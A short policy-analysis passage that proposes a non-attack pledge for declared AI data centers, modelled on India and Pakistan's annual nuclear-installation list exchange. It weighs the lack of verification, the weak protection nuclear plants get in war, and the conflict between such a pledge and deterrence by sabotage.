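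India and Pakistan exchanged lists of their nuclear installations for the 35th time in 2026, even though relations had been frozen since four days of fighting in May 2025 (RNA Media, *India, Pakistan Exchange Nuclear Installations List Under 1988 Pact Despite Frozen Ties*, 2026). The exchange is very simple, and a more demanding one might have collapsed. But the agreement has no means of checking compliance, and each side has questioned whether the other's list is complete (NTI, *India-Pakistan Non-Attack Agreement*). India has repeatedly proposed extending the ban on attacks to civilian and economic targets, which could include data centers, but Pakistan has refused.

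A similar promise for data centers would give governments a reason to declare them, since an undeclared site would have no protection. The promise should cover cyberattacks as well as bombs. But it would not guarantee safety in a war. The law of armed conflict already gives nuclear power stations special protection, yet drones damaged a reactor's containment structure at Ukraine's Zaporizhzhia plant in April 2024, according to VCDNP's *Mitigating the Threat of Attacks on Nuclear Facilities* (2025).

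A promise not to attack listed sites would also conflict with deterrence by sabotage, because a government cannot make that promise while threatening to sabotage its rival's listed sites. Negotiators could make an exception for sites that broke an agreed limit, but then a mistaken estimate of a site's power could become a justification for attacking it.
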